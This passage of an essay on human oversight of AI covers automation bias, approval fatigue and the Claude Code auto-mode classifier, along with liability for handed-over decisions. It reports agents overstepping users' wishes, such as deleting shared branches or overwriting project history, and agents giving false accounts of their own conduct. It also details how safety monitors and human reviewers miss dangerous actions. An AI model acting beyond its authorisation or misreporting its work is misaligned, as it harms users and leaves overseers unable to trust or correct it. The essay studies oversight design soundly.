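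Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong. The cues must be available in time, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. To act on them, the overseer needs the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention that is feasible in the circumstances. A nurse with the authority to change a drafted reply may suspect it is wrong but have no feasible way to correct it, because the patient's record is inaccessible and 40 other drafts are waiting.

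In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh, who work with the research institute Data & Society, set out a similar list for AI agents: knowing what the system can do, observing what it did, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time. They argue that the companies building agents mostly supply ways to intervene. Adding a pause button is easier than explaining clearly to the user what might need to be paused.

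Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows why an overseer has to see an agent's working as well as its answer. The laboratory was testing whether coding agents could do its routine analyses. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the error only when they went through the agent's working.

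Another task was to label each video frame according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging. The lead researcher first checked a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. But the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks right, so a person would need to know about this error to look for it.

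These cases come from one laboratory, and Passi and Singh don't estimate how common such faults are. But the cases show that an overseer who sees only the result may have no sign of a fault. Reading the full log can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents and left a log of 90 messages, 7,230 words long. At 240 words a minute, an overseer would need half an hour to read the log and check one line of output.

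### When the model's answer arrives with the case

A handover usually includes the model's draft or recommendation, which exposes the overseer to automation bias. That bias matters more here than elsewhere because the system hands over the cases where its answer is most likely to be wrong.

TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes a direct test from July 2026 by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say that they didn't know. Some saw an AI suggestion that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. These people were far less willing to admit ignorance. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. Real suggestions are sometimes right even when a model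 is unsure, so the loss of accuracy in real use would be smaller. But a hospital would want a nurse with a doubtful draft to be able to say "I don't know", and the suggestions made people less willing to say it.

Expertise doesn't seem to remove the influence. In October 2026, Anthropic published an experiment by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin with professional analysts. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 of them used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to judge whether a fictional advice programme for farms was working. They had to choose a method four times, each time between two reasonable options. Without telling the analysts, the researchers had instructed each agent to favour one option, chosen at random, and to argue for it without distorting the data.

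The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Those who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when it disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% credited them to the AI.

Both options were defensible, so analysts weren't wrong to follow the agent. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that the study covered one task with agents set up to take sides. The agent also had less influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when it didn't, but this gap was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in the researchers' main model.

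The experiment weakens the case for having people commit to a view before they see the model's, a common remedy in handover. These analysts had committed to a view, and most still changed it after seeing the model's. An overseer's agreement with the model is therefore poor evidence that the two reached the same conclusion independently.

### How people supervise an agent in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how users of Claude Code supervise it. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could choose to have every action approved automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

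Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be right, but interruptions could also rise without users paying more attention, because a user who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing it, while a user on automatic approval can only interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses how small the increase is.

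The study doesn't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments, so it can't show which of these explanations is right. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, and Anthropic's study makes two different comparisons of how often. In the body of the study, Anthropic writes that the agent asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The list of main findings, which Kostov reproduces in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, compares the agent with its users: on the most complex tasks, it stops to ask more than twice as often as they interrupt it. Both can be true, but only the first comparison bears on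 self-monitoring, because it suggests that the agent asks more when it has more reason to doubt itself. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

Most of these stops also differ from the handovers of an insurer's model. The agent offered a choice between approaches in 35% of the stops, requested test results or other diagnostic information in 21%, and requested approval before an action in only 11%. The user often had something the agent lacked, such as a preference or a password, so the handover could help even if the user was no better at programming than the agent.

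### Approval fatigue

People stop reading requests for approval because they arrive in large numbers and nearly all concern harmless commands. Engineers call this approval fatigue. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the commands probably deserved approval. But nearly half of active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let the agent run shell commands without asking, and most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything.

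To find out whether people check permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. A classifier, a model that judges whether an action is safe, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

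Attention also faded during the session. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

By the published counts, the testers would also have added little to the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it let through. Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of the ones that it missed.

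Anthropic sells the product and benefits from the conclusion. The testers were also working on somebody else's code and had nothing to lose if the command ran, so a developer protecting a live database might read more carefully. Anthropic's data from real use agree with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. However, a model graded the sessions, and people who choose manual approval may do different work from those who use the classifier.

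### A second model decides when to ask

Anthropic responded by letting the classifier handle most approvals. It made this "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the agent's actions, except harmless ones such as reading a file. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might sway it. A quick filter first makes a yes-or-no judgement, erring towards blocking. The classifier then reasons step by step about any action the filter flags. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the full process blocked 0.4%.

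When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. The system normally involves the user only if that fails, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, takes a similar approach. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations.

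A confidence threshold triggers a handover based on the working model's confidence, but the classifier ignores that and considers what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and it began deleting branches on the shared server. The agent was confident, but the classifier would block the deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible.

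In auto mode, no person sees the actions that the classifier allows, so the user has no chance to refuse one that it allows by mistake. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. Usually it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for example by taking "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A deployer that relied on auto mode would therefore still need to review a random sample of allowed actions.

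Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review when the stakes are high. The comparison with the testers fairly represents people who click through prompts, but it probably underrates people who read them.

### Losing skill and attention

Classifiers and better models make interventions rarer, and people are bad at watching for rare events. Gaube and colleagues list long periods of passive monitoring among the well-documented limits on human oversight. Passi and Singh add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent. A Drexel University professor quoted by Inc. Russia says that when a system works well for months, the employee learns that checking almost never changes the result, but the employer still expects the employee to step in and take responsibility when the system fails.

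People may also have too much to check. Inc. Russia reports that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by staff. The company estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced.

The evidence that people lose the skill to intervene is thinner. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 employees. According to a Japanese summary by HPかわさき, 「仕事の6割でAI活用、生産性50％増」, some worried that they were losing the deep skills needed to write and criticise code. Their worry doesn't measure a decline, and the pooled experiments don't establish long-term effects on skill. The crash of Air France Flight 447 suggests that the worry is plausible, though. Knowledge of the subject also appears to matter when an agent goes wrong. Anthropic found that experts in the relevant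 field recovered more easily from Claude Code's errors and misunderstandings, whether or not they were expert programmers.

Monotony makes oversight worse. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier focusing on borderline cases or on mistakes they knew the AI tended to make.

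### Would fewer handovers, with reasons attached, help?

That preference supports a common reply to fatigue. People may start to pay attention again if a system calls them rarely, only for cases that deserve attention, and explains why.

When dangerous actions are rare, a classifier can spare the user most of the unnecessary approval prompts. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. If the user must approve every action, only one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous one. A classifier with the error rates that Anthropic measured would flag about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 of the harmless ones. If only these went to the user, one prompt in six would concern a dangerous action, and a person might well read all 48 carefully.

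Two of Anthropic's figures also suggest that people haven't simply stopped paying attention. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The testers were about three times as likely to refuse a dangerous command early in a session as after 50 prompts. Neither figure is conclusive. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, without having found an error, and even early in a session the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands.

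A person who can approve flagged actions can also approve dangerous ones that the classifier caught. The testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate a person reviewing the eight flagged dangerous actions would let about seven go ahead. Anthropic and Cursor avoid this in most cases by returning the block to the agent first. A warning that explains why the system stopped should lead people to refuse more often, but the testers saw dangerous commands slipped into ordinary prompts without such warnings, so their results don't show how much more often.

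The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. In the 2024 review, showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence did not significantly change the results. In the 2026 review, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002), but the review doesn't report the same benefit over the better of the person or the AI alone. Generative models may give more useful explanations than older systems did, or the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

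Giving reviewers better reasons can also do harm. The analysts followed the agent because its arguments were good, but it would have argued just as fluently for the other option. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that they can't sway it, but a tired reviewer has no such protection. It would be safer to show reviewers the evidence that raised the doubt, such as a missing scan or two conflicting passages in a policy, and leave out the model's case for its preferred answer.

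Explanations may also work better if people find out whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review to record which experiments gave people feedback on outcomes. Combining feedback with explanations looked like a promising way for people and AI together to outperform the better of the two, but few experiments had studied it. Overseers at work often get no such feedback. A claims handler who approves a payment may never hear that the claim was fraudulent. An insurer could tell staff each week how their decisions on handed-over claims turned out, and mix in some old claims with known outcomes to keep them in practice. Most of the experiments behind this idea gave people the AI's advice and left the final decision to them, so the idea still needs testing on people who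 see only the cases a model couldn't settle.

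## Who is answerable when a person overrides the model

An overseer who gets no feedback on a decision may still hear about it later through a complaint. Suppose a hospital's model drafts replies to patients, and a nurse reviews the drafts it hands over. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to take for a sore knee. Ibuprofen and similar painkillers can cause serious bleeding when combined with warfarin, but the hospital's reply recommends one, and the patient ends up in intensive care.

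This could have happened in four ways. The nurse may have replaced the model's correct warning, replaced a wrong draft with another wrong answer, or approved a wrong draft. Or the model's confidence may have been high enough that the system sent its draft without showing it to anyone. The injury is the same each time, but who could have prevented it varies among the nurse, the hospital (which sets the threshold and decides how many drafts each nurse must read) and the provider (which supplies the model and often its confidence signal).

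### The model was right and the person overrode it

If the draft warned against ibuprofen and the nurse overruled it, the nurse is the obvious person to blame. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that a patient who sues for malpractice in the United States or Germany generally has to prove that the professional owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. An American jury usually decides whether there was a breach after hearing experts hired by each side, while a German court relies heavily on an expert it appoints. Both ask roughly what a competent professional would have done in the circumstances, and a model's advice can change how people answer.

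Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues measured this effect in two experiments with members of the public acting as jurors. The cases concerned radiologists using AI that reads scans, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. The participants also read a short description of the case instead of sitting through a trial.

The first experiment appeared in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 read about one who missed a cancer. Each person saw one of five versions of the case. One had no AI, two had an AI that also missed the abnormality, and two had an AI that found it. In one of the versions where the AI missed the abnormality, participants were also told that 1% of the scans it passes as clear contain one. In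 one of the versions where the AI found it, they were told that half of the scans it flags are false alarms. The table shows the share of participants who decided that the radiologist had breached the duty of care.

| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
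| AI found it, error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants were harsher when the AI had found the abnormality, by 17 points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. Bernstein's explanation, quoted in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, is that people tend to think AI gets everything right. Telling participants the false-alarm rate removed the difference in the bleed case. In the cancer case it reduced the difference by less than 6 points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people reading each version.

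The error rate matters because a radiologist can reasonably dismiss a warning that is wrong half the time, even if that warning later proves correct. Similarly, if the model was 60% confident in its draft, and drafts at that level are wrong four times in ten, the nurse who overruled it looks much less careless. A jury that learned only that the model had been right wouldn't know how often such warnings and drafts are wrong.

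The second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, varied whether the radiologist read a scan before seeing the AI's result. In the case participants judged, a patient arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke, and the treating doctor needed to rule out a brain bleed before giving a drug that makes bleeding worse. The AI correctly flagged a bleed, the radiologist reported none, and the drug caused irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with its result. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found a breach of duty after one reading and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. If the workflow made no difference, a gap at least this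 large would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 experiments.

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the figure after two readings is close to the one for cases without AI. But in both versions the radiologist saw a correct warning and rejected it, and the patient suffered the same harm. The experiment measured blame, so it can't show whether reading the scan first makes radiologists more accurate. Most of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment changed their minds even after stating a preference. A hospital that adopted two readings would therefore protect its radiologists in court, but it is unclear whether its patients would be safer.

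Tacconelli and colleagues tested whether overriding an AI counts against a doctor even when nobody says the AI was right. The 2,808 participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed by chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either followed the advice or rejected it and given the other dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

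| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose (overridden) | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Other dose (overridden) | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

Among US adults, overriding the AI lowered the doctor's rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the patient received. Even a doctor who gave the standard dose, the normal defence in a malpractice case, was rated lower if the AI had advised against it. German physicians also tended to rate doctors lower for overriding the AI, but the difference for the standard dose was small enough to be chance. The effects are modest, since every average was above the middle of the scale. Even so, they give overseers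 a reason to accept advice they doubt, because agreeing is safer for them if something goes wrong. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults, also found that people judged doctors less liable when they accepted the AI's advice.

The nurse could have prevented the injury by leaving the draft alone, but the hospital and the provider may have made that less likely. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists. Only 12 agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and only two trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. If a hospital sets a threshold that produces mostly false alarms, staff will learn to dismiss alarms, including correct ones.

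### The model was wrong and the person replaced its answer

Overriding a wrong answer usually means oversight worked, but it can still end in harm if the replacement is wrong too. For example, a model might recommend ibuprofen, and a nurse thinking only of the patient's stomach might change it to naproxen, which carries a similar bleeding risk.

The nurse chose the drug, and the model's draft never reached the patient, so it would be hard to show that the provider caused the injury. The hospital's position depends on why this nurse received the case. A pharmacist would probably have spotted the problem, and so might the nurse if the screen had shown the patient's medicines. A handover rule based only on the model's confidence sends the case to whoever is on duty, even if that person is no better placed than the model to answer it.

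Successful overrides also matter to accountability, though nobody has a reason to investigate them. If nurses at ten hospitals each correct the same dangerous advice about painkillers, no patient is hurt and the provider may never find out. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin proposes that deployers report serious failures and near misses to a central database. Negligence depends partly on what a company could have foreseen, so once the same fault had appeared there often enough, a provider could no longer plausibly call it unforeseeable. Hospitals would also lose that excuse, which may be one reason they would resist reporting.

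### The model was wrong and the person let it stand

If the nurse approved the wrong draft, the provider's model and the nurse both made the mistake. The first juror experiment suggests that relying on a machine does little to excuse the overseer. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, participants were only slightly more lenient than when there was no AI, and the difference could be chance. In the bleed case, they became much more lenient after learning that only 1% of the scans the AI passes as clear contain an abnormality, and 34% found a breach.

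The more reliable a system is known to be, the less people blame the person who failed to catch its rare mistakes. That seems fair to the radiologist, but it creates a problem for the patient. Participants judged only the radiologist, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have blamed the hospital or the AI's maker instead, or thought nobody was at fault.

The blame an overseer deserves also depends on what choice they had. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to monitor a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights. On each flight, an alarm signalled a handover, and ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some groups, a simulated AI greyed out actions it judged unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The AI never removed the right action, but on the last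 flight every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they and others were.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, and felt they had known less and had less influence on the outcome. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ. All groups held the developer equally responsible. According to the paper's abstract, views of the AI's responsibility didn't differ between groups either, but the results include a significant difference between the groups with one option and six.

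Participants with one option made the best decisions, since the AI had chosen for them. Cutting the options from six to two did not measurably improve accuracy, so in this experiment the restriction made the drone safer only when it left the person no choice.

Nobody could have saved the drone on the last flight, yet people with two or more options felt more responsible than people with one. This suggests that feeling responsible depended more on appearing to have a choice than on being able to prevent the crash. Another explanation is that people with more options had also crashed more drones on earlier flights by choosing badly. The participants weren't trained overseers and nothing real was at stake, so professionals might respond differently.

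A nurse whose screen offers only an "approve" button can in theory refuse, but the participants with one option rejected it only 22 times in about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might add options nobody would sensibly pick, so that the overseer still seems to be making a decision. They argue that such pseudo-choices shouldn't count as human oversight under the EU AI Act. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that arrangements of this kind often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that courts and lawmakers should look at the arrangement before blaming that person.

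In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly, while the safety driver was watching a television show. Htin recounts that Uber reached a civil settlement with the family and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver was inattentive, but Uber had assigned one person to watch a system that rarely needed help, a task people are known to do badly, and it could have designed the job differently.

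If the hospital gives the nurse 40 drafts and no medication list, its position is similar to Uber's. Htin argues that a deployer should count as negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities. That design would include training staff on how the system fails and, where the stakes are high, requiring them to do something active before they see its answer. The provider could have prevented the injury with a better model, but its signal did get the wrong draft to a person, and the failures came after that.

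### The model was wrong and never handed over

If the model was 96% confident in its advice and the threshold for review was 75%, the nurse never saw the draft and can't reasonably be held answerable for it. A hospital might still try to blame the nurse if its procedures name them as the person who "oversees" all replies. Whether the hospital or the provider is answerable depends on how often drafts with that confidence are wrong.

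If 4% of the replies sent to patients without review are wrong, the provider's signal was as accurate as promised, and the hospital chose to accept those mistakes. If 20% are wrong, the signal is badly calibrated. The provider may then be at fault for supplying it, but the hospital could have found the problem by checking some of its own past replies. A provider that described its scores as a rough ranking, with no promise about accuracy, would have a good defence against a hospital that treated them as probabilities.

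American negligence law has a well-known test for whether the hospital should have done more, called the Learned Hand formula after the judge who proposed it. A party is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. This is almost the same as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule for when to hand over, which compares the cost of a review with the chance of an error multiplied by its cost. The important difference is whose losses count. Suppose a nurse's review costs $5 and the hospital reckons that a wrong reply costs it $100 in complaints. At 96% confidence, the expected cost of an error is $4, so the hospital saves money by sending the reply unread. If a wrong reply costs the patient $10,000 on average, the expected loss is $400, and a court applying the formula would expect the hospital to pay for the review.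 A threshold that minimises the deployer's own costs can therefore be negligent.

Htin doubts that courts can apply the formula reliably to AI. The effort needed to verify a model's output is hard to estimate, so judges and juries may reason backwards from the accident and assume that somebody was careless. Htin proposes shifting the burden of proof. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer showed that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Texas already protects developers that comply with certain frameworks, including one from the US standards agency NIST, but US law has no general presumption of this kind. Such a presumption would do little about the hospital's threshold, because the hospital chose it, not the developer.

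A deployer could also stop relying on the model to flag when it needs checking. Shankar, in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, argues that the trigger for human attention should not depend on the system's self-assessment. The hospital could send every reply that mentions a blood thinner to a nurse, regardless of the model's confidence. That rule would have caught this case, but it wouldn't catch dangers that nobody had thought of, so the hospital would still need to check random samples.

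*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned an automated answer that no employee had checked. After his grandmother died, a man asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the same website said that the airline didn't give such refunds after travel, and the airline rejected his claim. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, suggesting in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

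A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed. According to *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, by Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, the tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and treated the chatbot as part of the website. It held that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its statements accurate, and that a customer had no reason to know which part of the site to believe. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) puts the total at C$812.02. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple enough for them to adopt.

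Marcus, in *Google liable for hallucinations*, welcomed a June 2026 ruling that held Google, a provider, responsible for falsehoods generated by its AI, and hoped that other countries would follow it. This ruling and the Air Canada decision make it harder for a company to disown what its AI tells the public, but neither divides responsibility between an overseer, a deployer and a separate provider. The Air Canada case would have raised that question if the airline had bought its chatbot from another company and had an employee approve the doubtful answers.

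### Who pays in the European Union

The injured patient may soon have a stronger claim in Europe than in the United States. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products, even if the manufacturers weren't careless. It replaces a 1985 law and expressly includes software. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), it also treats the providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

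Member states must put the revised EU Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market from that date. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had adopted its law by June. Germany published its law on 27 October, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had still not published a draft. Systems already on the market stay under the old rules, although Jones Day notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. On 8 October 2026, the UK's Law Commission opened a consultation on a similar change, and it expects to report in late 2027.

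The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that aren't used for work at all. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. The patient could therefore seek compensation under it, but an insurance customer whose claim a model wrongly rejected couldn't, and neither could a job applicant or Mr Moffatt. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives a language model's bad career advice as an example of what falls outside the German law.

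Article 13 may be the most useful provision for the patient, because it prevents a manufacturer's liability from being reduced when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If the model's defective advice injured the patient, the provider can't pay less on the grounds that the nurse should have caught the mistake. This limits the moral crumple zone, at least for physical harm, though the provider might still try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. The injured person's own fault can reduce the payment, which matters if patients use a chatbot directly and ignore its warnings.

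Proving that software was defective is hard for somebody who has never seen it, so the directive helps with evidence in two ways. Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. The court will also presume that the product was defective if

- the provider doesn't disclose the evidence
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm
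- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in normal use.

If the case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions. When the AI Act's rules on logging and human oversight take effect for high-risk systems, breaking them might count as breaking a mandatory safety rule.

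German courts will also be able to order third parties, including suppliers and software companies, to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A hospital might therefore have to produce its handover records in a lawsuit against the model's provider. But if a third party refuses, the court can't presume that the product was defective.

The hospital isn't normally a manufacturer, but it becomes one if it develops a system for its own use or substantially modifies one it bought. A hospital that builds its own harness around a commercial model might therefore qualify, and the model's provider could then be liable too, as the maker of a defective component. Article 7 matters to a company that sells an error detector separately, because if a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so counts towards a finding that it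 is defective.

None of this helps the patient much if the nurse overrode correct advice from the model, because the advice wasn't defective. The patient would have to sue the nurse or the hospital under national rules that require proof of fault. The same is true if the patient blames the hospital's threshold or staffing. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in such cases, but dropped it from its work programme on 11 February 2025. Bauer notes that no successor is planned. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, dates the formal withdrawal to later in 2025 and describes a wider European shift from liability towards compliance rules.

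The patient has new ways to get evidence from the provider, but has only what national law already offered against a hospital that isn't a manufacturer, even though the hospital made some of the most important decisions.

### What a useful record contains

Whichever law applies, a court needs evidence of what happened. Under the directive, patients have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible, and claims normally expire after ten years. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is far too short to cover these periods. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months may also destroy evidence that would have cleared it.

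A court or auditor would need at least six entries for each handover. The middle column shows what those entries might contain if the nurse approved the draft recommending ibuprofen.

| Entry | Example | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Confidence of 62% | Whether the provider's signal detected the doubt |
| Threshold | 75%, set by the hospital in March | Whether the hospital accepted too much risk |
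| Reason for handover | Patient's other medicines unknown | Whether the nurse was told what to check |
| What the person saw | The question and the draft, but no medication list | Whether the nurse could have caught the error |
| Decision | Approved after 20 seconds | Who let the reply go out |
| Person's reason | Blank | Whether the nurse exercised any judgement |

If the record held only the decision, the nurse would look careless. The other entries show that the signal worked and the threshold was high enough, but the hospital's screen left out the list the nurse needed. Had the screen included it, the nurse would bear more of the responsibility. Either the nurse or the hospital could still be responsible for the 20 seconds, so the record should also show how many drafts were waiting.

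The record also has to cover cases the model did not hand to a person. If the reply went out at 96% confidence without review, the last three entries would be empty, but the signal and the threshold would still show why the model kept the case. To judge whether keeping it was reasonable, the court would also need to know how often replies at 96% confidence had been wrong before the injury.

Error rates also help the overseer. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the scan. If the record contains only the AI's warning and the radiologist's contrary report, the radiologist may face the harsh judgement that Bernstein and colleagues found. The record would be fairer if it also included the AI's false-alarm rate and any reading the radiologist made before seeing the AI's result.

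The overseer's reason is the hardest log entry to collect honestly. A reason written after a complaint is weak evidence, and overseers will soon fill a compulsory box with "agreed". Requiring a reason only for overrides makes agreeing with the model quicker than disagreeing, which adds to the existing legal incentive to agree. Asking for a few words in both cases would be better, perhaps for a random share of decisions. The harness should write the other entries, since agents have given false accounts of their own conduct.

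CLEAR's traces, the "accountable" part of "tuning-free accountable intervention", would supply about half of this record. CLEAR calculates the entropy it uses as a signal and identifies the concept whose prediction was uncertain, which is a good reason for a handover. It separates confident from uncertain cases with k-means, so the threshold depends on the cases being sorted. The same review might count as uncertain one week and confident the next, so a deployer would have to save the threshold that applied that day.

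The entries for what the person saw, what they decided and why would be blank, because CLEAR never brings in a person. Its trace does show how much each concept contributed to the label, which the six entries do not. That would help a provider find the faulty judgement, but it wouldn't help a court decide whether the provider, the deployer or the overseer is answerable. A deployer could fill the blank entries by handing a person any concept that is still doubtful after the extra computation. For the Phoenix bar, the person would see the sentence about hip hop, the model's change from positive to unknown, and a space to enter their own judgement about the noise.
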